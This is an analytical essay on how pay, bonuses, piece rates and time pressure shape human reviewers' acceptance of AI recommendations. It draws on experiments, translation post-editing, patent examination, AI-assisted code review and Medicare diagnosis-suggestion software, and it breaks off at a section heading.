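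Jain and colleagues' later experiments suggest that skill matters more than the bonus did. These experiments used the same pool of raters, many of whom had had more practice by then, and unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. The bonus had added at most 1.6 points. Better raters may have been more likely to come back, so practice may not explain the whole gain. Despite their greater skill, raters who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those working alone.

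Bonuses can improve accuracy even when people see the AI's advice without asking for it, as reviewers do. Two of the film experiments differed mainly in whether people had to ask for advice. The bonus raised the share of correct answers by 5 points when they had to ask and by 7 points when the advice appeared automatically. People can evidently reject advice that is in front of them, so the bonus doesn't seem to work mainly by discouraging them from asking. The form of the advice seems to matter more than whether people asked for it, since Jain and colleagues' raters went wrong when they saw the assistant's verdict with its reasoning but not when they saw only its evidence.

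Reviewers' beliefs about the AI may explain these results better than any of the four. In the earlier model, checking is worthwhile if e(aS − b) is greater than λ, but a reviewer rarely knows the true error rate e and has to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 20 cents more than a wrong one, every answer is scored, and the reviewer values the effort of checking at 3 cents. A reviewer who believes the AI is wrong a quarter of the time expects to gain 5 cents by checking, so they check. One who believes it is wrong one time in 20 expects to gain only 1 cent, so they confirm the AI's answer without checking. To get the second reviewer to check, the employer would have to more than triple the reward or, if it knows how often the AI is wrong, tell them, which is cheaper.

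None of these studies varied both the participants' beliefs and the bonus, so this explanation is still a guess, but it fits Beck and colleagues' results, in which attitudes to AI mattered more than the prize.

### How researchers pay participants, and how employers pay reviewers

We can learn even less about pay at work from most experiments on decisions with AI advice, because they were not designed to study pay. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies from a search of research on crowdworkers up to November 2023. Of these, 47 combined a basic fee with a bonus, more than a third mentioned only a basic fee, and eight did not mention payment. Thirty-six papers gave a purpose for the payment, usually to make the situation more realistic, for instance by imitating the stakes of a real decision.

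A bonus of a dollar or two is a poor substitute for the stakes of real work, where a caseworker who confirms a wrong refusal may harm someone they have met, and a doctor may end up in court. Some of the researchers in the review acknowledge this, and one team warned that its findings might not apply to real workplaces, where people have other motives and more at stake. The few studies in the review that deliberately varied the payment had conflicting results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to how much people trusted a model.

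Crowdworkers may also have reason to doubt an announced bonus. Kaur and colleagues found a couple of studies in which researchers told participants one payment rule and followed another. In one, they said at least the top half would receive $2, then paid it to everyone. Haduong and Smith likewise ended up paying all their participants the same $10. Workers who have seen this happen several times might stop adjusting their effort to the announced rule. Only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers had communicated the payment scheme.

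In one respect, the experiments give accuracy bonuses a better chance than most employers could, because the researchers knew the right answers and scored every decision against them (an audit share a of 100% in the model). An employer who audits one decision in 20 would have to pay 20 times as much per correct audited decision to give reviewers the same incentive to check, so a 20-cent difference between right and wrong would become $4. Jain and colleagues got their correct answers by having three specially trained raters judge every sentence, which would cost an employer more than the review itself.

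In other respects the experiments may understate what pay can do. They lasted minutes or hours, so participants had no time to learn which recommendations tend to be wrong. They also had little reason to learn, since they would never see the task again. A reviewer with a permanent job and a regular accuracy bonus could earn more over time by learning from their mistakes, if somebody told them what those mistakes were. Kaur and colleagues included only studies of crowdworkers, excluding those that relied solely on an organisation's own staff. Holstein and colleagues describe the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored, which seems particularly true for people who do such work for a living.

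## What happens when pay depends on accepting or changing the machine's answer?

No experiment seems to have paid people directly for confirming an AI's advice. Researchers who vary pay usually reward right answers or penalise wrong ones, as in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered experiment in which people count objects with an AI's help. We therefore have to infer the effect of a confirmation bonus from related cases, and in most of those people were paid for departing from the machine's answer.

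### Managers who pay less for overrides

In an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, described in a press release on ResponseSource, managers set bonuses for people who had either followed or overridden an AI's recommendation. Some managers could see all the recommendations, others only one or none. People who overrode the AI received smaller bonuses, even when their own judgement had led to a better decision. According to the press release, this makes employees follow the AI out of fear of punishment.

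The managers' habits created something close to a confirmation bonus, though nobody announced one. A penalty for overriding the AI, whether the override is correct or wrong, works like b in the earlier model. The press release gives no figures, so the penalty may have been large or trivial. A laboratory experiment also can't establish the release's claim that many organisations rely too much on AI.

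It is also unclear whether the managers were reacting to the decision or its outcome. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025) reports that they based bonuses on outcomes, but according to the press release, they based them on the decision. A manager who sees only the decision may reasonably assume that the AI was more likely to be right. Showing that manager the results would help, but it would do little to change a manager who already knew that the override had worked and still paid less.

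### A bonus for answering independently

Holstein and colleagues tested the reverse of a confirmation bonus in their model. They added an independence bonus, θ, for each correct answer to offset the effort of solving a task alone. If a person is right with probability P_H, the bonus is worth θ × P_H on average, so it offsets an effort of λ when θ = λ/P_H. For someone who values the effort at 5 cents, the bonus must be about 5.6 cents if they are right 90% of the time and 10 cents if they are right 50% of the time.

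The experiment had 180 participants from Prolific, 60 in each of three groups. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Each image came with the AI's suggested category, its confidence and any bonus available. Participants could accept the suggestion or click to solve the image themselves, using a grid of the 16 categories that no longer showed the suggestion. The AI was right on half of the 30 images. People usually got ten images right that the AI got wrong, the reverse was true for another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

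All three schemes had a maximum payout of £1.80, on top of a £1 fee for taking part.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct independent answer | None | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's suggestion accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
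| Accuracy where humans do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| "Independent" answers that matched the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people clicked to accept the machine's suggestions. The targeted bonus did so mainly on the images where it was offered. That group accepted 10.1% of suggestions on those images and 45.2% on the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either group.

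### Copying the answer to collect the bonus

The last row of the table helps explain why accuracy changed so little. The bonus went to anyone who clicked "solve" and then gave the right answer, even if the AI had just suggested it. Participants could remember the suggestion, click "solve" and pick the same category from the grid.

Holstein and colleagues set the fixed bonus so that two extreme strategies would pay the same. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 15 right answers at 3p each, or 45p. Someone who solved every image alone, at an estimated 20 seconds each, would have time for 15 images and get about 7.5 right at 6p each, also 45p. But someone who copied all 30 suggestions through the "solve" button would get 15 right at 6p each, or 90p. Copying takes only an extra click or two, and the time limit allowed ten seconds per image, so a reviewer could copy every suggestion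 in time and earn twice as much as with either of the other strategies.

With the targeted bonus, copying a correct suggestion raised the pay from 3p to 9p, but only on images where the AI was unsure and its suggestion was more likely to be wrong. That probably explains why fewer answers matched the AI's in this group than in the fixed-bonus group.

Some of the matching was honest, since 17.3% of independent answers agreed with the AI's even among participants without a bonus, who had no reason to copy. But some participants said they solved images themselves for the money when they already agreed with the AI. For the ten images that the AI got right and people usually got wrong, the acceptance and accuracy figures together imply that about 30% of independent answers were right without a bonus, compared with roughly 77% under the fixed bonus and 73% under the targeted one. A few pence can't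 have made people that much better at recognising distorted pictures, so those who would otherwise have accepted the AI's suggestion were probably entering it as their own answer.

Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of how much people relied on the AI here. With the fixed bonus, the share of suggestions accepted was more than 37 percentage points lower than without a bonus, but the share of final answers that agreed with the AI was only about seven points lower (52%, compared with about 59%). Agreement includes both accepted suggestions and independent answers that matched the AI's.

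### How reliable are the differences?

The paper presents even the small differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is surprising with only 60 people in each group. The relevant measure is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. A t-statistic then compares the difference with what chance alone might produce, and researchers usually call a result significant when t is above about 2. For two groups of 60 people,

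t ≈ d × √(60/2) ≈ 5.5 × d.

An effect of 0.10 should therefore give a t of about 0.55. Holstein and colleagues report 6.01.

| Compared with no bonus | Effect size d | t reported | t expected with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, fixed bonus | −1.59 | −133 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97 | −7.3 |
| Accuracy, fixed bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
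| Accuracy where humans do better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The likely cause is the weighting. Participants completed different numbers of images, so Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to those whose results were more precise. The weight was n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of images completed and p is the person's accuracy or acceptance rate. Someone who completed 25 images with 64% accuracy gets a weight of 25/(0.64 × 0.36), about 110. If the calculation treated that weight as a number of people, a group of 60 would count as roughly 6,600, and an effect of 0.10 would give a t of nearly 6. This is an inference from the published figures, but it fits them well.

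The fall in acceptance remains statistically significant after the correction, but the accuracy differences do not, including the gain of more than seven points on images where humans do better than the AI. That gain may be real, but confirming an effect of this size would require about 250 people per group, and confirming an effect of 0.10 would require nearly 1,600.

Weighting also shifted the averages. Under the fixed bonus, overall acceptance was 13.0%, which is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%). This couldn't happen with an ordinary average, but the formula gives someone who accepted 5% of suggestions about five times the weight of someone who accepted half. Simple averages of the three rates are 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one. Acceptance still falls substantially with either bonus, but with these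 figures the share of final answers agreeing with the AI hardly changes under the fixed bonus.

Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus improved accuracy only on the images where it was offered, because the gain was significant on those images and not on the others. But the gains were 1.3 percentage points on the bonus images and 1.0 on the others, so close that the comparison provides almost no evidence about where the bonus worked.

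Speed also matters to employers. The targeted-bonus group was the most accurate but completed the fewest images, so its members averaged about 15.4 right answers, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with a fixed bonus. The targeted-bonus group also reported a higher mental load than the group without a bonus.

### From an independence bonus to a confirmation bonus

Participants clearly noticed which button paid more. A bonus for confirming would make the other button pay more, and it would be surprising if reviewers ignored that. It is harder to guess how many would confirm a suggestion they knew was wrong. Without a bonus, people accepted only 22% of the suggestions on images where humans do better than the AI. Many of them could presumably see the error, and a few pence might not have persuaded them to accept it.

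A confirmation bonus could nevertheless do more damage than the independence bonus did. In this experiment, people who agreed with the AI could collect the independence bonus and still submit the answer they believed in. When the AI is wrong, however, reviewers can collect a confirmation bonus only by accepting its answer.

### Paying for more than the AI advised

*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) studied pay that could work directly against the AI's advice. In the experiment, 120 medical students in China answered 20 exam questions, each describing a patient and listing five medicines. Only one medicine was correct, but students could choose two. They answered alone, saw ChatGPT's recommendation of a single medicine, then answered again. Each answer also determined a donation to a charity for sick children, which was largest when the student chose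 only the correct medicine.

| Student's choice | Flat pay | Pay for quantity | Pay matched to the patient's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct medicine only | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 6 yuan |
| The correct one and a wrong one | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 4.5 yuan |
| One wrong medicine | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 1.5 yuan |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 0 yuan |

When students were paid for quantity, one who followed the AI exactly earned half as much as one who added a second medicine. Even so, the AI's advice reduced double prescriptions under all three pay schemes. The reduction was greatest, at 62%, when pay matched the patient's interest.

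The pay rules may explain why. Under the matched scheme, a second medicine earned a student 3 yuan if it was right and lost them 1.5 yuan if it was wrong, so adding one raised their expected pay only if its chance of being right was above one in three. An unsure student might often think it was. But ChatGPT was right about 74% of the time, which left 26% for the other four medicines combined, so a student who trusted it had no financial reason to add one. Under pay for quantity, a second medicine always earned another 2 yuan, however good the advice was. Some students evidently cared more about the patients, or about answering correctly, than about that money.

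Wang and colleagues also suggest paying doctors who use AI when their decisions both match its recommendations and serve the patient's welfare, particularly when the AI advises against unnecessary treatment. This would be a confirmation bonus with a condition, and they did not test it. The welfare condition would matter in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are about a quarter of the total. Since agreement is much easier to measure than patients' welfare, the bonus could easily come to depend on agreement alone.

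In some jobs, following the advice takes more work than ignoring it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes a field experiment in which an algorithm advised Japanese vending-machine workers on which drinks to stock. The workers had incentives to raise sales but were unwilling to follow the advice, mainly because it meant more work. Extra pay for following it could have compensated them for that work, whereas a reviewer who confirms a recommendation with one click has no extra work to be compensated for.

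### Translators who correct machine translation

Translators were paid to correct machine translations long before chatbots existed. In post-editing, a translator receives a machine's draft and corrects each sentence or accepts it if it is good enough. Clients often pay a flat rate per word of the original text, so the translator earns the same for accepting a sentence as for rewriting it. Under this piece rate, time spent checking lowers the translator's hourly earnings. Other clients pay according to how much the translator changes, which rewards overriding the machine.

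*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024), a study of gender bias in machine translation, compared what the two methods would pay for the same text. Italian, Spanish and German mark gender in many words that are neutral in English, such as "friend", and Google Translate tends to choose the masculine form. The 88 participants corrected its drafts so that the people mentioned were all women in one version and all men in the other. The table shows averages for professionals translating into Italian, assuming a full translation price of 9 cents per word.

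| | Feminine version | Masculine version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the English original | 5,629 words | 5,629 words |
| Edits per 100 words | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Editing time | 2 h 43 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Fee at a flat rate (35% of the full price) | €177.30 | €177.30 |
| Fee by amount edited (35% below 10 edits per 100 words, 40% from 10 to 20) | €202.63 | €177.30 |

At the flat rate, the translator does 71 more minutes of work on the feminine version for no extra pay. Paying by the amount edited adds €25.33, or about €21 an hour for the extra time. The masculine version pays roughly €116 an hour. That figure is too high because the recorded time excludes sentences the translator didn't change, but even if the true rate were much lower, the extra corrections would still be poorly paid by comparison.

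Savoldi and colleagues warn that unfair pay could lead translators to make fewer corrections than the text needs. They did not test this, since they calculated the fees but did not pay them to participants. No experiment seems to have compared the two methods of payment on the same texts, so we can only reason about how they affect quality.

High-school students who did one of the Italian tasks as part of their schoolwork provide some indirect evidence about what a flat rate would favour. They worked faster than the professionals and made fewer changes. In the masculine version, they made 1.8 edits per 100 words, while the professionals made 5.5. Savoldi and colleagues found that the students had corrected the gendered words but done almost nothing to improve the rest. A flat rate would have paid the students more per hour than the professionals for the same text.

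Payment by amount edited has the opposite weakness, because it rewards unnecessary changes. A translator who has made 9.5 edits per 100 words in a text of this length could swap about 28 more words for synonyms, move the whole job into the higher band and earn an extra €25.33, or about 90 cents per swap. Translators may need little encouragement to make such changes. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), post-editors worked on a human translation as well as machine drafts. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the similarity between draft and edited version was 0.90 for the human translation and averaged 0.75 for the machine drafts. Some of the changes to the human translation may have corrected mistakes, but others were probably a matter of taste.

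Counting edits also measures work unreliably. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) explains that the usual measures count the words a translator inserts, deletes, replaces or moves, and that these counts are an imperfect measure of the work of correcting errors. A translator may spend ten minutes finding the right legal term and then change one word. In Savoldi and colleagues' data, the correlation between the extra edits a sentence needed in the feminine version and the extra time it took was 0.54, so edits accounted for less than a third of the variation in extra time.

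Setting a fair flat rate in advance isn't easy either. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing in several languages, found that translators changed Google Translate's output most in Ukrainian and much less in Italian or Dutch. Automatic quality scores were poor predictors of how much effort a draft would need. A client who sets rates by these scores may overpay for easy drafts and underpay for difficult ones, where translators then have the most reason to leave errors uncorrected.

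A needless change to a translated sentence often leaves it just as correct, so an audit has nothing to penalise. But an audit can catch a reviewer who overrides a correct recommendation to approve or reject a claim. As with a confirmation bonus, a reviewer paid for each override would profit from rejecting a recommendation they know is right only if the payment were larger than aS, the expected loss from an audit. If the payment is 20 cents and a dollar is at stake in each audited case, auditing more than one decision in five would remove the profit.

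## What does rewarding fast review do to accuracy?

Under a piece rate, such as $0.50 a case, a reviewer can earn more per hour only by finishing more cases.

| Time per case | Cases per hour | Gross hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | $90 |
| 1 minute | 60 | $30 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | $15 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | $6 |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on a case instead of 20 seconds could have used the extra 100 seconds to confirm five more cases and earn $2.50. In the earlier inequality, e(aS − b) > λ, λ is therefore $2.50. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the employer audits every decision, and there is no confirmation bonus, then checking benefits the reviewer only when a right decision is worth at least $25 more to them than a wrong one, which is 50 times the fee for the case. The calculation assumes that another case is always waiting. When the day's queue holds only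 40 cases, a fast reviewer gains free time but no extra money.

Few employers would keep paying reviewers $90 an hour to click "confirm". If most reviewers take 20 seconds per review, the employer can cut the rate to about 8 cents per review and still pay them $15 an hour, but a reviewer who keeps taking two minutes then earns $2.50 an hour. A quota puts the same pressure to work quickly on reviewers paid by the hour.

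### Answering for speed or for accuracy

Psychologists studied how people divide their attention between speed and accuracy long before current AI systems existed. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft for course credit. They had to use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and press a button when something happened. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a slow response counted as a miss.

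Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the instruments, and 23% followed all six.

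This probably had more to do with the joystick, which needed constant attention, so every look at a gauge took attention away from it. Blind trust in the aid can't explain the result, because the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their performance. Some participants were accountable for accuracy, some for response time and others for other goals. Automation bias was lower among those accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance, so the effect evidently depended on what people had to account for. The result for overall performance suggests that employers can include speed among reviewers'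 goals as long as accuracy counts too. However, nobody's pay was at stake, and having to explain oneself to another person may affect behaviour differently from a bonus.

### Time limits and AI advice

Hurrying can make a reviewer skip the check or leave it unfinished. People who see a number or an answer before making their own judgement tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One explanation is that they start from the answer they were shown and adjust until they run out of time or effort. Rastogi and colleagues applied this idea to AI advice in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), with two experiments on Mechanical Turk. The first varied how long people had for each decision and found that extra time helped them move away from the AI's answer when it was wrong. The second tested dividing limited time so that people had longer for cases where the AI was less confident.

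More time can increase agreement with the AI as well as reduce it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the recommendation. Hurried people may stay with whichever answer came first, which would explain both effects. In most review work, the AI's answer comes first.

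An employer who wants speed also has a reason to keep showing reviewers the AI's recommendation before they decide. In another experiment from the same study, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, with similar accuracy. Asking reviewers for their own answer first would protect them from anchoring on the AI's, but it would slow them down and, if they are in a hurry, make them more likely to ignore good advice.

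*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its inaccurate advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

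A common measure called the weight of advice shows how that can happen. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an expert correctly estimates 40% and the AI estimates 60%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, the final answer is 48%, and with a weight of 0.5 it is 50%. Each counts as one error, but the second is larger. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and more when time was short. A reviewer who can only confirm or override cannot give an answer in between, so the same increase in weight could turn some overrides into confirmations.

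The AI's advice improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure, so the study does not show that hurried experts would be better off without it. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the advice less. These comparisons are uncertain because the study had only 28 participants. A countdown is also stricter than a piece rate, which lets reviewers slow down if they accept lower earnings.

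In an experiment by Haduong and Smith, people who took longer over a decision were also better at resisting wrong AI advice, but they rejected correct advice more often. The researchers did not assign people to decide slowly, so harder cases or more sceptical people could account for some of this. If the pattern does reflect time, rewarding speed would lead reviewers to miss more AI errors but wrongly override the AI less often, and the employer might not notice any loss of accuracy.

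The careful reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 60 of 100 errors and wrongly overrode 45 of 900 correct recommendations, was 91.5% accurate. Suppose this reviewer speeds up and catches only 40 errors but makes only 20 wrong overrides. Accuracy rises to 92%, although 20 more wrong recommendations take effect.

### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence from a real workplace concerns people who decided without AI. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studies examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, who spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who wants to reject it must find and explain a reason. A shortage of time therefore favours granting the patent, much as it favours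 confirming an AI's recommendation.

Each promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner is allowed per application by 10% to 15%, and examiners at the highest level have about half as long as those at the lowest. In data covering 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

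This gap between grades could have other causes. Senior examiners have more experience, and Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, cites earlier work by Lemley and Sampat in which more experienced examiners granted more patents. Experience may change how examiners judge an application, or people inclined to grant patents may stay in the job longer.

To separate these explanations, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. This removes lasting differences between examiners who stay and those who leave. The effect of experience is harder to remove because all examiners gain experience as they are promoted, but they gain it gradually, whereas their time allowance drops at each promotion. Grants should therefore rise steadily between promotions if experience is responsible, and jump at each promotion if the time allowance is.

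When patent examiners were promoted, they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The lower quality matters because more grants could have been an improvement if junior examiners had been rejecting good applications. But a promotion may also bring other changes, such as less supervision, and an examiner with more freedom might grant more patents even with the same hours for each application.

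According to IPWatchdog, Frakes and Wasserman also estimate that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This is an extrapolation, because doubling the most junior examiners' time would add far more than any promotion in the data took away.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer contrary evidence. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are proposed code changes that have been added to the main codebase, usually after review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new changes as written by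 AI.

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Proposed changes that were merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. He and colleagues describe the share of changes merged as essentially flat, although the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. On these measures, working much faster seems to have done little harm.

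Each reviewer, however, had about twice as many changes to handle, because the number of changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

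Flat revert rates are good evidence against a sudden surge in changes bad enough that someone had to undo them. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Either way, someone has to notice the fault first, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

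Revert rates also depend on how good the code was before review. Suppose 5% of proposed changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, so two faulty changes in every 100 proposed get through. If better AI tools reduce the faulty share to 2.5% but overworked reviewers catch only 20%, two in every 100 still get through. If people later find and undo the same proportion of these, the revert rate stays flat even though the share of faults that reviewers catch has fallen by two thirds. The automated reviews could also hide a decline by catching faults that people used to catch.

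The study can't show what a bonus would do, either. The mandate set a goal for the whole engineering organisation and measured authors' output, but it did not pay reviewers for each approval. Output barely changed when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and then grew with use. The study does show how reviewers cope when AI produces work faster than they can read it. Paying reviewers for each approval would have made the silent approvals more profitable.

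The decline in human review may also be less general than it appears from this one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that had no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

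The review rate for changes made by people running fleets of AI agents fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to 40%, so some of the drop below 30% came from new projects joining the data.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even a reviewer who looks at every case may miss a larger share of the AI's errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

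People who rarely find anything seem to miss more partly because they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a find. Stopping sooner resembles the effect of a piece rate. Wolfe and colleagues' participants declared an image empty much more quickly when the tools they were searching for were rare, even though they had no financial reason to hurry.

Training does not remove the problem. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained screeners also missed rare targets. It also matters how rare each kind of target is. In a luggage-search game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.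 A reviewer could likewise become good at spotting an AI's usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one. Reading a benefit claim is a different task from searching an X-ray, though, so the size of the effect may differ.

A better AI can still leave fewer errors in total, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. With Wolfe and colleagues' figures, reviewers would miss 35 errors in 1,000 cases with 500 errors, and three in 1,000 cases with 10. At $0.50 a case, the employer pays $500 either way. That is about $1.08 for each error caught in the first situation and about $71 for each of the seven caught in the second.

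The earlier model treated d, the share of errors that a check finds, as fixed, but the prevalence effect probably makes d fall along with the error rate, which further reduces the expected gain from checking. Suppose S is $1, the employer audits everything and there is no bonus for confirming. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and d falls from 90% to 70%, the expected gain from a check drops from 9 cents to 0.7 cents. Most of that drop comes from the lower error rate, and the rest comes from the lower d.

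Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) confirmed that people respond faster and miss more when targets are rare, but found that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Participants had apparently seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Review software that makes each decision final and immediately opens the next case prevents such corrections. An "undo" button would allow them, and using it would take a reviewer on a piece rate no more than a few seconds.

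## What followed when doctors were rewarded for acting on suggested diagnoses?

More than half of the people in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member and pays more for sicker members, so that insurers have no reason to avoid them. This system, called risk adjustment, gives each member a risk score based largely on the diagnoses that doctors record each year. The average score across Medicare is 1.0. In 2024, a diabetes diagnosis added 0.166 to a member's score, which raised the insurer's payment by about $1,700 a year, and a diagnosis of congestive heart failure raised it by about $3,600, according to Herman, Bannow and colleagues (2024) in *How UnitedHealth harnesses its physician empire to squeeze profits out of patients*,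 an investigation by the health news site STAT.

Some insurers use software to search for diagnoses that would raise the score, but a doctor has to add each one to the patient's record before the insurer can claim money for it. The doctor therefore acts as a reviewer, who confirms a suggested diagnosis by recording it and overrides it by refusing. Two large organisations reportedly rewarded doctors for acting on such suggestions. Their schemes resemble a confirmation bonus more closely than any of the experiments do, but most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit, former employees and journalists.

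### From a search of the records to a claim

Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California, both insures and treats its members. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) accused it of collecting money for invalid diagnoses. In January 2026, five Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims about their conduct from 2009 to 2018. The department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* says the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

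Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of litigation, and that the case was a dispute about how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. Both sides then agreed to drop the case, as recorded in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal of the United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention*, filed on 16 March 2026. The account of Kaiser's methods below is the government's, although much of it quotes Kaiser's own emails and training slides.

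Kaiser's algorithms searched patients' records for keywords, test results and medicines that might point to undiagnosed conditions. Another search, called "refresh", looked for diagnoses from earlier years that no doctor had recorded again in the current year. Kaiser searched only for conditions that brought extra payment, and only in the records of patients it could collect that payment for. When two auditors discussed looking for signs of a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy covered only conditions in the payment models.

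Doctors often received a list of suggested diagnoses before a visit. If they didn't record one, they received a request afterwards, sometimes months later, to add it to their notes on the visit. This addition, called an addendum, is legitimate if the doctor dealt with the condition and forgot to write it down. Medicare accepts a diagnosis from an outpatient visit only if the condition required or affected the patient's care at that visit. Kaiser's software could insert a ready-made statement that the doctor remembered the visit. Kaiser then sent the diagnosis code to the government and received a higher payment.

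The messages often left out evidence against the diagnosis. An algorithm might run at the start of the year on old data, and Kaiser generally didn't check the result against what happened at the later visit. In Colorado, one message suggested a breathing disorder found only in obese people, and it went out for every patient receiving oxygen. A doctor who got a message like this added the disorder to the record of a patient who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds, a body mass index of about 16. The doctor could have caught the error by checking the patient's weight.

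### Easy to confirm and hard to refuse

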